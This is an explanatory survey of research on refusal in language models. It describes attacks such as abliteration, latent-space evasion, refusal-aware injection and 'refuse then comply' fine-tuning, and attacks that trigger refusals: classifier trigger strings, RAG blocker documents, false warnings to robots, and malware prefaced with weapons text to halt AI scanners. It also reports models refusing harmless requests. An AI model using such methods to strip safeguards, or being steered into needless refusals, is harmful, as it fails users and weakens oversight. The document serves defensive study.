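The study covered 13 open models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Before the change they refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and afterwards far fewer. Adding *r* made models refuse even harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. These experiments showed that changing the activations changes the model's behaviour, whereas a probe's accuracy shows only that the activations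 contain information about refusal.

An attacker can make the change permanent by applying the same subtraction to the weights that write to the residual stream. Arditi and colleagues estimate that this costs under $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model, and the method needs no examples of harmful answers. Hobbyists call it *abliteration*. According to *INSEP* (2026), a paper on defences, open-source tools now automate it.

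The edited Qwen models complied with 78% to 84% of 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set. The edited Llama 2 models complied with only 4% to 23% when they had their default system prompt, but with 61% to 80% without it. The system prompt is a weak defence, because anyone who has the weights can leave it out. For the largest model in each family, scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic changed by no more than 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA fell by 1 to 3.5 points, perhaps because its questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

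In the same study, one optimised string of the kind described earlier suppressed the refusal direction in a small Qwen model to roughly the level seen with a harmless request, while a random string of the same length did not. Attention heads carry information from one token to another. The heads that contributed most to the refusal direction had been drawing on the harmful instruction, but they drew on the string instead once it was added. This is one string on one model, but it suggests that a prompt can disable the same mechanism as a weight edit.

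### Refusal evasion as an attack on a probe

Removing the direction works very well on some models and hardly at all on others. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models*, explain why with the same kind of linear probe as before, trained this time to predict refusals. Its raw score is

*φ*(*x*) = *w*ᵀ*x* + *b*

The probe predicts a refusal when *φ*(*x*) is positive and an answer when it is negative. The points where *φ*(*x*) = 0 form a flat boundary between the two. If *w* is the refusal direction *r̂* and *b* is zero, Arditi's formula moves an activation to the nearest point on that boundary. This is the smallest change that stops the probe from predicting a refusal, but it leaves the activation where the probe is least certain, so the model may still refuse.

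Piras and colleagues therefore push the activation further, using

*x*′ = *x* − (*φ*(*x*) + *m*)*w*

where *w* has length 1 and *m* is a margin that sets how far past the boundary the activation lands. With *m* = 0 the formula gives the old method again. They trained a separate probe for each layer and let an automatic search choose the layers and margins.

Across 15 models, including reasoning models and models that read images, the attack succeeded 88% of the time on average, compared with 47% for removing the single direction. Most of the gain came from models where the older method had failed. On OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, success rose from 0.6% to 87%, whereas on Qwen 2.5 32B it rose only from 87% to 91%. In a second version, the researchers calculated the shift once from the prompt and added it to every token, with no further correction during the reply. This version worked about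 as well, and often better.

Some of this gap may come from the test conditions. Both teams tested the older method on Llama 2 7B with HarmBench's standard requests, but Piras and colleagues report a 1.8% success rate, while Arditi and colleagues had reported 23% with the default system prompt and 80% without it. When Piras's team tuned the rival methods on four models, the gap narrowed, with the strongest rival reaching 80% and their own attack 91%.

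The attacker has to alter activations while the model runs, which requires the weights and suitable hardware, and a company's ordinary API doesn't allow it. Steering a model all the time can also make it worse at other tasks. The attack assumes a flat boundary between refused and answered requests, so Piras and colleagues suggest that training that leaves no such boundary could weaken it.

### One direction or several?

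Arditi and colleagues called their work an existence proof and did not settle what their directions mean. They wrote that a direction that controls refusals might represent "harm" or "danger". Later research suggests that refusal is more complicated, but the simple method still works on many models.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cones of directions that control refusal. Each cone is built from up to five directions at right angles to one another, and mixing them in any positive amounts gives a direction that also controls refusal. The paper reports such cones in every model tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Deleting one direction may leave others in place, which could explain some of the cases where abliteration does badly.

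*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because a request is too vague. Each kind has its own direction, but steering models along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of features that all the kinds share, and says that other features, specific to each kind, affect how the model words its refusal. If so, an attacker can treat all these kinds of refusal as one.

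For defenders, it matters more whether a model still represents a request as harmful after it has stopped refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) measures harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and refusal at the formatting tokens after it. Pushing Llama 3 along the direction for either one made it refuse harmless requests, but in a task designed to tell them apart, the two directions had opposite effects. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, interprets this line of work to mean that a model can still represent a request as harmful internally while a jailbreak suppresses the refusal.

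Mann, Caspary and colleagues argue nearly the opposite in *Refusal Is More Than A Single Direction*. In their account, a model refuses when its internal measure of harm passes a threshold, and jailbreaks succeed by lowering that measure. Their paper carries less weight because it is informal and based mainly on one small model, Gemma 3 4B, and on two styles of jailbreak. Both accounts could hold for different jailbreaks, since Kirch and colleagues found that attacks work through different features of the prompt. A probe that looks for harm would then catch jailbreaks that suppress only the refusal but miss those that also disguise the harm.

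### Protecting weights that anyone can edit

Once a developer has published a model's weights, an attacker can work on them offline for as long as they like. The developer can't ban the attacker or patch their copy, so any defences have to be built into the weights before release.

One defense is to make the refusal direction hard to find. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the weights so that random stand-ins replace the activations that lead to refusal, then corrects later parts of the model to process the stand-ins properly. After abliteration, the defended Llama 3 8B had a refusal score only 2.16 points higher than the undefended version. On Gemma 2 9B the gain was 14.7 points, but the defense reduced the model's general usefulness more than it did on Llama. Gemma's rate of harmful output stayed about the same despite the extra refusals.

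*INSEP* instead brings the harmful and harmless activations closer together along the direction that abliteration estimates, so the model has to represent refusal in some other structure. The paper also criticises the testing of earlier defences, each of which had faced at most one abliteration-type attack. It tests seven defences against five attacks on eight models, and distinguishes a model that refuses from one that the defence has merely broken.

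Even a perfectly hidden direction would block only one way of removing refusals. *Fool's Gold* (2026) lists others, such as further training on harmful examples and pruning, which deletes parts of the network. It proposes "defensive deception", in which a developer alters the content of the model's answers in advance, since removing refusals leaves in place whatever determines that content. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) tests another approach, using versions of a small model with safety built into their original training data. The theory is that safety spread widely through a model is harder to erase than a single direction added at the end.

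New releases don't seem to be getting steadily harder to abliterate. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares recent Qwen, Gemma, Olmo and Mistral models with their predecessors and finds that the newer ones are "not uniformly" harder.

### Interrupting a refusal as it begins

Stock openings also let an attacker interrupt a refusal as it starts. In *From Threat to Tool*, Chae, Jin and Kim (2025) built a program that tracks how likely a model's next token is to be one of those that appear most often in its refusals. When the average probability of these tokens passes a threshold, the program inserts a prepared phrase into the reply, as if the model had written it, and the model continues from there. The program also keeps the model from ending its answer early. They call this method *refusal-aware adaptive injection*.

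On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmful replies rose from 2% to 61%, averaged over four sets of harmful requests and four ways of judging the answers. On Qwen 2.5 7B, it rose from 5% to 59%. Mistral 7B started at 27% because its safety training was weaker, and rose to 60%.

Timing explains much of the effect. Qwen tended to start refusing at its first or second token and Llama at around its third, though either could start more than a dozen tokens in. Mistral usually refused later than both. An attacker who always puts the phrase at the beginning misses these late refusals. On AdvBench, Llama gave harmful answers 51% of the time with a fixed opening and 93% of the time with a phrase inserted when needed.

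The attacker must be able to see token probabilities and write into the model's half of the conversation. Someone running an open model can do both, but an ordinary chat user can do neither. A company that offers an API can block the attack by not accepting text that begins the model's reply.

Chae and colleagues mainly wanted the attack to produce training data. Safety training often uses pairs of replies, one the model should prefer and one it should avoid, and a safe model rarely produces the bad one. Their program gets both from the same model, using the original refusal as the good reply and the injected answer as the bad one. A safety classifier checks the labels. They drew the prompts from a set of 2,000 harmful requests and used a training method that averages over the length of each reply, since refusals are much shorter than harmful answers.

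The trained models resisted jailbreak tests better and kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The researchers tried this only on Mistral 7B and Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, and left out Llama and Qwen because those models were already well protected and had less to gain. The result is encouraging for developers with a weakly protected model, but it is little evidence of how much the best-protected ones would improve.

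### Refusing first and answering anyway

Some companies let customers *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on their own examples, for instance to teach it a firm's house style. The companies first scan the examples for harmful content. To get past the scan, attackers have used examples that contain nothing harmful.

Early attacks of this kind taught the model to open every reply cheerfully. In *No, of Course I Can!*, Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) countered them by having the original, aligned model write the first 15 tokens of each reply, about a sentence, and the fine-tuned model write the rest. This cut the success of two such attacks by 71% on average, because the fine-tuning had changed little beyond the opening.

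The researchers then designed an attack that this defence can't stop. Each of their training examples contains a harmless question, a refusal on safety grounds, and then a helpful answer. In the magicians' case, the model would decline to give the society's opening hours and then give them. After enough examples, the model no longer stops writing when it refuses.

Kazdan and colleagues explain the difference with a formula. If *Q* is a harmful request, *R* a refusal at the start of the reply and *H* a harmful answer, then

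*P*(*H*|*Q*) = *P*(*H*|*R*,*Q*) · *P*(*R*|*Q*) + *P*(*H*|not *R*,*Q*) · *P*(not *R*|*Q*)

Earlier attacks made *R* less likely. The new one raises *P*(*H*|*R*,*Q*), the chance of a harmful answer *after* a refusal. The researchers measured each part on Llama 3 8B, forcing the opening words where necessary:

| Fine-tuning examples | Refuses first | Harmful after a refusal | Harmful without a refusal | Harmful overall |
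|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 4% | 87% | 9% |
| Cheerful openings | 13% | 3% | 86% | 56% |
| Obedient persona | 17% | 5% | 87% | 73% |
| Refuse, then comply | 86% | 65% | 87% | 56% |

The most worrying result in the table is for the untouched model, which gave a harmful answer 87% of the time when something prevented it from refusing at the start. Nearly all of its protection therefore lay in the first few words of its response.

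With 1,000 training examples, the attack raised GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers from 9% to 57%, and Claude 3 Haiku's from 1% to 72%. The GPT-4o version cost about $85, and OpenAI paid the researchers a bug bounty for reporting it. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 10.2% of the attack's examples, hardly more than the 9.8% it flagged in the harmless dataset the researchers built them from.

The usual defences did poorly. On open models, the attack succeeded 35% to 66% of the time with no defence, and 29% to 60% of the time when the original model wrote the opening of the reply. Forcing a refusal at the start sometimes helped the attacker, because it supplied the phrase that the model had learned to ignore. With Llama Guard, a safety classifier that checked the whole reply, the attack still succeeded 31% to 47% of the time. Kazdan and colleagues suspect that the refusal at the top caused it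 to classify the reply as harmless. To catch this attack, a classifier would need training on replies that refuse and then comply.

Guo and colleagues' attack, published about a year later, is even simpler. They put a fragment of a refusal in front of each ordinary answer. For example, the answer to a question about the primary colours starts with "I can't provide" and then lists the colours. They call the result *refusal unlearning*. After training on 1,000 of these examples, the share of safe replies on AdvBench fell from 94% to 34% for Llama 3.1 8B and from nearly 100% to 43% for GPT-OSS-20B. The team tested 13 open models and three commercial ones. They trained the commercial models on the full dataset of about 52,000 examples, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's share of safe replies fell from nearly 100% to 54%.

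Fine-tuning on harmless material alone can weaken a model's safety, so Guo and colleagues also trained models on the same questions and answers without the fragments. Llama's share of safe replies then fell only to 88%. Replacing the fragments with random words also had less effect, particularly on Gemma 2 2B. The attack also made GPT-OSS much worse at writing database queries, while the Gemma 2 models kept most of their ability.

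They also argue mathematically that an opening which strongly triggers refusal makes the attack more effective, because training on harmless questions then carries over more fully to harmful ones. The proof assumes that a model's internal state separates cleanly into a refusal part and an ordinary part. The research on multiple directions gives some reason to doubt this. If the conclusion holds anyway, developers could make the attack harder by training models to refuse in more varied ways.

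Any customer of a fine-tuning service can carry out either attack, as can anyone with a model's weights. Chat users can't get the same effect by pasting examples into a conversation. Guo and colleagues tried up to ten examples and saw no loss of safety. The companies that sell fine-tuning are therefore in the best position to stop these attacks. They could look for training examples that attach a refusal to an innocent question, which contain nothing harmful for a content filter to flag, and they could test each customer's finished model on harmful requests before switching it on.

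## How can planted text make an AI system refuse legitimate work?

*Denial of service by refusal* is an attack that makes an AI system refuse legitimate work, usually with planted text that resembles something the system should stop. A compost maker might use it to keep a garden shop's chatbot from reporting that bags split, and a malware writer might use it to make an AI scanner stop before it reaches the harmful code.

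These attacks make a system refuse legitimate requests (false positives), whereas jailbreaks make it accept harmful ones (false negatives). An ordinary denial-of-service attack overwhelms a server with traffic, but a few planted words can be enough to cause a refusal. The victim may not suspect an attack, because chatbots refuse requests every day. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) point out in *Machine Against the RAG* that a reader can check a wrong answer against the facts, but not a refusal.

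### A short string that sets off the classifier

*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) studies programs that insert each user's message into a *prompt template*, which is standard text stored in a file on the user's computer. The garden shop's staff might use one that asks for short answers in plain English. If an attacker adds a few words to that file, the program sends them with every later question, and the safeguard on the company's server checks the question and the added words together.

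An attacker could reach the file through a software flaw, or publish a useful-looking template and wait for people to copy it. Zhang and colleagues considered four kinds of attacker, each with different access:

| What the attacker has | What the attacker does | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The template and a copy of the safeguard | Searches for a string using the safeguard's internal values | 97.4% on Llama Guard 3 |
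| The template and the system's replies | Tries random changes to a string | 85.1% on Llama Guard 3, 52.7% on GPT-3.5, 15.5% on GPT-4o |
| A way to add training examples | Pairs harmless questions with refusals | 57.4% on GPT-3.5, 2.3% on GPT-4o |
| The template and a way to add training examples | Trains the model to refuse when it sees a trigger sentence | 77.8% on GPT-3.5, 12.5% on GPT-4o |

Llama Guard is Meta's family of open-weight safety classifiers, so anyone can have the copy that the strongest attack needs. The search for a string begins with an openly harmful request, which the classifier flags almost wherever it appears. The program then shortens and scrambles the request while checking that the classifier still objects. It scores each candidate string *a* with

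*L*(*a*) = *E*(*a*) + 0.0001 · *n*(*a*)² + 0.1 · *s*(*a*)

and looks for the lowest total. *E* is low when the classifier is likely to answer "unsafe" to harmless prompts that have the string attached. *n* is the number of characters, and *s* measures how close the string's meaning still is to the harmful request it started from. The length term adds 0.56 for a string of 75 characters but only 0.09 for one of 30, so the search has good reason to keep cutting.

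In each round, the program tries 24 substitutions, using the same gradient calculation that other attackers use to build jailbreak strings. It also tries 8 deletions, aimed at tokens that contribute little to the "unsafe" verdict. It tests the resulting strings on a dozen harmless prompts, discards any that block too few of them, and starts the next round with the lowest-scoring string that remains. In one 50-round run, the program reduced a grammatical request for something terrible to a handful of unrelated words and fragments.

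Adding strings of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3 block 97.4% of harmless requests from a test set that included mathematics, programming and logic problems. The strings used only English words but could include offensive ones, which a person might notice in a template. When Zhang and colleagues also banned a list of toxic words, the strings were longer, at about 49 characters, but worked just as well. Strings were less effective at a random point in the request than at the end, and short questions were easier to block than long ones.

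Newer versions of Llama Guard were more vulnerable. When the planted text could use any vocabulary and was inserted at a random position, it caused the first version to block 53.5% of requests and the third to block 83.5%. Zhang and colleagues blame safeguard developers' lack of attention to false positives. That seems fair, since developers usually test a classifier's false positives on ordinary text rather than text designed to cause them.

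The attack was much weaker on commercial chatbots. Strings built for Llama Guard 3 blocked 65.8% of requests on Llama Guard 2 but only 0.7% on GPT-4o. The researchers credit GPT-4o's reasoning, although it isn't a reasoning model in the usual sense. It may just be better at recognising that nonsense text after a maths problem isn't a request. The training attacks, which needed only 10 or 20 examples, also worked far better on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4o. Their trigger was an ordinary polite sentence that wouldn't stand out in a template.

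Zhang and colleagues tried two defences that other teams had designed against jailbreaks. One makes random changes to the input, in the hope of breaking the attacker's finely tuned string. The other adds a string optimised to counteract the attacker's. Both reduced the attack's success, but they also made the classifiers much less accurate. Even with no attack, the classifiers caught fewer than 30% of harmful prompts and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones. The researchers therefore recommended ordinary computer security, plus a manual check of the whole setup when a user sees an unusual number of refusals.

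An attacker who can edit files on someone's computer can usually do worse things than make a chatbot unhelpful. But some AI agents add the contents of files to the model's input, and whoever controls such a file can plant the same string there without editing a template.

### Documents that stop an answer

Many chatbots look things up before they reply. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search program finds the documents in a collection that best match the user's question, and the model writes its answer from them. If strangers can add to the collection, as they can with reviews, forums and wikis, an attacker can plant text there without access to anybody's computer.

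Suppose the garden shop's chatbot searches customer reviews. The compost maker posts a review that the search will retrieve whenever someone asks which compost gets the most complaints. Most of the text the model receives still comes from honest reviews, but the model declines to answer.

Shafran and colleagues call such a review a "blocker" document and build it from two parts. The first repeats the user's question so that the blocker closely matches the search. With this part, the search picked the blocker more than 97% of the time for its own question and never for any other. The second part is meant to cause the refusal, and the researchers compared three ways of writing it. The simplest is a direct instruction to ignore the other documents and decline. Another is to ask GPT-4 for a text that would lead a model to decline.

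The third is a search by trial and error. The attacker starts with 50 meaningless tokens, picks one position at random and tries 32 replacements there. For each version, the attacker updates the document, asks the chatbot the question and measures how closely the reply resembles a refusal. The version that scores best goes into the next round. The attacker sees only the chatbot's replies and doesn't need to know which model it uses.

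On six small and medium-sized open models, this search blocked between 28% and 73% of the questions that the system had answered before. Plain instructions blocked up to 90%, but they work only if the model follows instructions found in documents, which developers increasingly train models not to do. The texts written by GPT-4 did worse than both in almost every setting. A blocker made for one of these models worked on another at most 19% of the time, so the attacker had to develop the blocker on the system they wanted to stop.

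Models that scored higher on a standard safety benchmark were also easier to block. The pattern is only suggestive with so few models, but it makes sense because the benchmark partly rewards reluctance to produce anything that might be unsafe.

In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) present TabooRAG, an attack that removes the need to practise on the target. It plants a readable document that makes answering a question look risky, without using instructions or gibberish. If the question is who someone is, the document might describe a court's protective order covering that person's identity. The model then refuses because answering appears to break a rule it has learned to follow.

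The attacker prepares each document in a private simulation. One language model, GPT-5.2 in the main tests, invents rival documents about the question, then writes a blocking document in the style of an encyclopedia or a legal notice. A search program checks that fewer than three of the rivals rank above the blocking document. If it passes, a practice model (DeepSeek-V3.2) tries to answer the question, and a judge model decides whether the practice model declined. After a failure, the writing model gets a record of what went wrong and tries again. Approaches that work go into a library for similar questions. Without this library, the attack's success rate against GPT-5.2 fell from 76% to 46% on one of the three question sets.

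Li and colleagues then added one document per question to RAG systems built on nine models, using 200 questions from each set. They also tested a version in which Meta's Prompt Guard, a small classifier that detects prompt injection, screened every document before it entered the collection. With this screening, TabooRAG still blocked answers to 62% of questions on average, compared with 37% for the best rival attack in each setting. One of those rivals, which puts an instruction to refuse inside a safety warning, blocked 88% of GPT-5.2's answers on the HotpotQA question set without screening but none with it.

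Documents prepared on one model worked well on others. Those written to stop Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, stopped GPT-5.2 from answering in 83% of cases, more often than they stopped Llama itself. Li and colleagues attribute this to *alignment homogeneity*, the tendency of different companies to train their models to refuse in roughly the same situations. That is a reasonable inference, but their measure counts any failure to answer, so some of the transfer may come from models being made uncertain about the facts rather than from refusals to discuss forbidden content.

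The researchers also tested six defences on a system that used GPT-5.2:

| Defence | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
| Reword the question before searching | 74.1% | 43.8% | 95.4% |
| Look for injected instructions | 76.9% | 71.2% | 83.1% |
| Check that each document fits the question | 71.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% |
| Review the refusal afterwards | 75.9% | 66.0% | 93.8% |
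| Check that new documents are plausible | 75.0% | 64.7% | 92.3% |
| Screen new documents for fake news | 53.7% | 67.3% | 76.9% |

*Share of questions blocked, from Li and colleagues.*

Reviewing the refusal barely helped, because the planted document gives the reviewer a good reason to agree with the refusal. Some filters made matters slightly worse. When they removed legitimate documents from the search results and kept the planted one, the model had less to answer from. The plausibility check failed because the planted documents were full of specific files, events and dates. When Li and colleagues left those details out, the share that passed dropped from 96% to 15%.

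These experiments assume that the attacker knows the question word for word, which is realistic for a standard form or a very common query but less so for an open chat. The systems were also built for the study, and nobody tested the documents on a public search engine. Still, the attack can take few enough model calls to be a concern. TabooRAG needed about nine calls to a language model per document, whereas Shafran and colleagues' search needed nearly 4,000 when Li's team ran it.

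### False alarms for robots

A robot that takes spoken commands has to listen to strangers, because a passer-by may be the first to see that someone is about to get hurt. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) tested how such robots respond to false warnings. An attacker could hide a cheap speaker behind a warehouse shelf and play short phrases that sound like real warnings.

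The researchers simulated a household robot controlled by a language model that can also read images. At each step, the model received a picture of the room, a transcript of what the microphone had picked up, the conversation so far and a task such as fetching a bottle. It then chose one of 25 actions. The researchers inserted ordinary phrases of a few words into the transcript, such as a command to stop or a report that a motor was overheating. They did not optimise the phrases or play any sound.

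When the system prompt included an instruction to trust the audio, the five most effective phrases stopped the robot an average of 68% of the time across four models. Reports of danger worked poorly when the model could check them against the camera image. A reported spill on the floor hardly ever stopped the robot, whereas a reported overheating motor did so several times as often, presumably because the model couldn't use the image to rule it out.

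Variety made a large difference. In another test, with the six most effective phrases, the researchers compared one warning with three:

| Model | One warning | The same warning three times | Three different warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 80.0% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 64.6% | 59.4% | 95.6% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 38.3% | 29.2% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 70.0% | 43.3% | 90.0% |

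*Share of trials in which the robot stopped.*

Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of the same emergency. This fits the models' written reasoning, which often linked the two warnings into a single story. A safety engineer would want a robot to add up evidence this way, but the transcript doesn't show that both warnings came from one speaker.

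The researchers then tried six system prompts meant to protect the robot. One told the model to treat all audio as unreliable, which cut the average rate of stops from 68% to 12%, but the robots then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. Under this prompt, instead of stopping, Qwen kept announcing that it had heard the warning and would ignore it, and each announcement took the place of a useful action. When these announcements are counted, Qwen was disrupted in 98% of trials with the attack. But Qwen also often stalled under this prompt when nobody was attacking it, and Steinberg and Gal estimate that the attack itself added about 31 percentage points.

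In Qwen at least, the robot seems to stop because it follows instructions, rather than because of safety training. The researchers repeated the test on an abliterated version of the model, one without its refusal direction. Across all phrases and defences, the edited model stopped 14.5% of the time and the original 13.8%, so removing the refusal direction didn't reduce the stops. The same may not hold for chatbots that stop at forbidden topics, where refusal training matters much more.

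Steinberg and Gal acknowledge that someone near a robot can also unplug it or stand in its way. Breaking into the online service that transcribes speech for a whole fleet of robots would be more serious.

### The test string that stopped Claude

The best-known case outside a laboratory began with a test string that Anthropic published in its documentation. Claude refused every time a developer sent it the string. Developers could therefore check how their apps coped when one of Claude's classifiers stopped a reply, without having to write anything forbidden.

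Claude reacted to the string wherever it appeared. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* lists places where an attacker could leave it, including support tickets, wiki pages, program logs and shared chats. He calls this a risk in how developers combine Claude with text they don't control, not a flaw in Claude itself. That seems a little generous, since Anthropic had chosen to put a control signal in the same channel as everyone's data. Similarly, in 2024, an image with a blocked name hidden in it could end a ChatGPT conversation.

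Because apps resend the conversation with each new message, a string that appeared once in the stored history made Claude refuse every later message. If a customer pasted it into a shared support chat, the assistant would refuse everyone there until somebody deleted that message or cleared the history. An app that replayed its history automatically could keep failing until an engineer found the cause.

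The string was also useful to people with something to hide. Frichette describes a customer who plants it in their own account so that an automated compliance check can't finish. This can go unnoticed, according to Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*. In many agents, the model decides which tools to run and in what order. If it stops before deciding, no tool runs, the agent gathers no evidence, and the record can look like that of a job that finished normally.

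Website owners have also used the string to keep Claude off their pages. The blogger Aphyr, fed up with spam written by language models, put it on every page of the blog. When Aphyr asked Claude what was on a page, the app paused the chat and showed a notice that its safety filters had flagged the conversation. In Aphyr's tests, the string worked only when the page marked it up as computer code. Claude also often read a stored copy of a page, so the change would not take effect for some days. One commenter wondered about adding the string to code repositories so that Claude would refuse to work on them, and Aphyr thought that would probably work.

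This was a crude way to keep machines out. It affected only Claude, and it also stopped people who had an innocent reason to ask Claude about a page. It didn't prevent copying, because Claude had to read the page before reacting. Another commenter, Relma Black, predicted that Anthropic would soon remove the string from its documentation and accept such a signal only in a separate part of a developer's request. That would be a sounder design, because the author of a web page can't access that part.

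By May 2026 Anthropic had changed Claude's behaviour so that the string no longer triggered the refusal, and Frichette now marks the technique as deprecated. Text that a classifier flags for its content can still cause a refusal, though less predictably than the string did.

### Malware that opens with a forbidden request

Programmers usually rely on packages of ready-made code from public registries, chiefly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. An attacker who slips malware into a package can reach everyone who installs it, so many teams ask a language model to inspect new packages. Models are good at this because they can often recognise that code contains something hidden even when they can't unscramble it.

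In June 2026, attackers spreading a family of malware called Shai-Hulud put a passage about weapons at the top of a malicious file. The passage had no effect on the program and was apparently meant to make an AI scanner refuse before it reported the malicious code below it.

In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, David Cohen (2026) of the security company JFrog describes one such file from an npm package. The attacker left the package's real library code in place as cover, and the file ran as soon as anyone installed the package. The malware in the file was a large scrambled block of a kind that analysts already knew, but the opening text, which resembled classified documents about weapon systems, was new. Earlier attackers had planted messages saying that the file was safe, whereas this attacker only needed the scanner to stop.

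Cohen gave the same file to several models in the ways people normally use them: through chatbots and APIs, inside the coding agent Claude Code, and on a local machine.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude | Blocked in every mode |
| Gemini, through its API | Blocked |
| Gemini, in its chatbot | Found the malware |
| ChatGPT | Found the malware and the planted text |
| DeepSeek | Found the malware and the planted text |
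| Qwen, running locally | Found the malware and the planted text |

The two results for Gemini suggest that the outcome depended less on the model's skill than on the safeguards around it. In the blocked cases, Cohen saw the model begin to point out the suspicious code, and sometimes the planted text as well, before a guardrail replaced the analysis with a refusal. The same behaviour leaves half-finished answers on chatbots' screens, but here it removed a correct warning.

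The table is a poor basis for choosing a scanner because it covers only one file, and Cohen warns that the results will change as companies adjust their guardrails. Claude's caution about weapons may well be worth having in a public chatbot, but it is a serious weakness in a scanner if the program that calls Claude can't handle a refusal.

A badly designed scanner prompts the model to check whether a file is dangerous, searches the reply for a warning, and approves the file if it finds none. A refusal contains no warning, so the file passes. The mistake is easy to make with Claude's API, which reports a classifier's refusal as a successful request. Besides "dangerous" and "nothing found", the scanner needs a third result for files that were not examined.

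The PyPI packages came from the same broader campaign, in a wave that researchers called Hades, and other companies analysed them. The Hacker News' *Hades PyPI Attack* (2026) reports that the security firm Socket initially counted 37 malicious files across 19 packages, built to run when Python starts. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* covers Socket's findings on the weapons text. The affected packages included genuine tools for biologists and fakes whose names differed from popular packages by a letter or so. SecurityWeek put the total across npm and PyPI at 471 malicious items.

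Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud Hades wave hits six PyPI bioinformatics packages* describes the layout of one of these files. The first 99 lines were a comment, which a computer skips when it runs the code. The attackers disguised the comment as a secret briefing, in which they told the model that it had no restrictions and asked for help with biological and nuclear weapons. They presumably expected it to refuse. All of the working malware was on line 101.

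Socket's researchers called this a practical trick against naive scanners that rely on a language model first, but "not a magical bypass against static detection". The security writer Bruce Schneier also quoted this passage in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*. Static detection means examining code without running it, for instance by searching for known patterns, so a paragraph about weapons doesn't affect it. Cohen's test adds direct evidence that such text can stop leading models, but it doesn't show how many companies had scanners that would then let the file through.

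### Treating a refusal as no result

A simple fix, and the most useful one, is to have the scanner record a refusal as "not examined" and send the file elsewhere, such as to an isolated machine that can run it safely or to a human analyst. Security Boulevard's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) gives the same advice and also recommends a waiting period before anyone can install a new release, which leaves time for this second check. The file's opening text is also a clue, since the developer of a legitimate package has little reason to include a message designed to make an AI scanner refuse.

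This rule stops malware from passing unexamined, but it doesn't end the denial of service. An attacker who can get alarming text into many harmless packages can fill the analysts' queue, and a company that blocks every refused file will delay its own updates. A customer waiting for an answer from the garden shop usually has no analyst to turn to. Switching to another model helps if that model's safeguards react differently to the same text, but this is less promising against TabooRAG, whose documents triggered refusals in nine models.

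Cohen also recommends putting the suspect file inside a clearly marked block and telling the model that everything in it is material to examine. This makes it harder for an attacker to give the model instructions through the file, but it may not affect a separate safety classifier, which can react to the weapons text anywhere in the file. Cohen notes that a scanner reading the whole file at once would still have refused if the text had come at the end. Removing comments before the scan would have dealt with the PyPI files, but Clive Robinson, a reader of Schneier's blog, observed that an attacker can put words into variable names instead.

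Separation works better when it happens before the text reaches the model. In the robot study, false warnings succeeded 2% to 4% of the time when the operator typed instructions through a separate channel, compared with 5% to 14% when the operator's words also arrived as audio. Steinberg and Gal want designers to go further, for example by verifying a speaker's voice before the words reach the model, or by having hardware that doesn't depend on a language model handle emergency stops, but they didn't test either idea. Voice checks would also need an exception for strangers shouting genuine warnings, such as that a child is in the way.

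Documents are harder to separate, because a RAG system exists to let the model read what other people wrote. A shop could accept reviews only from verified buyers, which would make planting a review more expensive. It could also have the chatbot list the reviews it found whenever it declines to answer, so the customer can still read about the split bags.

For malware, analysis without AI remains the strongest protection. Fixed rules can catch all three signs that Cohen's file was malicious: a package that was presented as containing only type definitions but ran a program on installation, a scrambled block that the code unpacked and executed, and an unexpected dependency on a JavaScript tool called Bun. Fixed rules are weaker against disguises that nobody has written a rule for. Teams added language models to catch those, so dropping the models would let some disguised malware through again.

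## Why did ChatGPT stop at certain people's names, and did the law require it?

For about a year and a half, ChatGPT ended any conversation in which certain people's full names came up, because OpenAI had put those names on a blocklist. Most people first heard of the blocklist in late November 2024 because of the name "David Mayer". OpenAI then said it had blocked that name by mistake, but it has never explained why it blocked the others.

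### From Brian Hood to David Mayer

Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had helped expose bribery at a company owned by the country's central bank. ChatGPT falsely told users that he had gone to prison for bribery. In early 2023 his lawyers threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation and gave it 28 days to fix the problem, which is the time Australian law generally allows a publisher to offer amends.

Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that OpenAI agreed within the 28 days to filter out the false statements. No court ruled on the matter. The programmer Simon Willison, in a short 2024 post that shares the article's title, calls this an out-of-court settlement, but according to other accounts, Hood dropped the matter in early 2024.

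ChatGPT's filter blocked much more than the false statements. In mid-2023, a reporter covering the dispute for Ars Technica found that ChatGPT stopped at the name "Brian Hood" whatever the question. A reader of the technology blog Techdirt had noticed the same thing about a month after Hood's threat, but few others paid attention.

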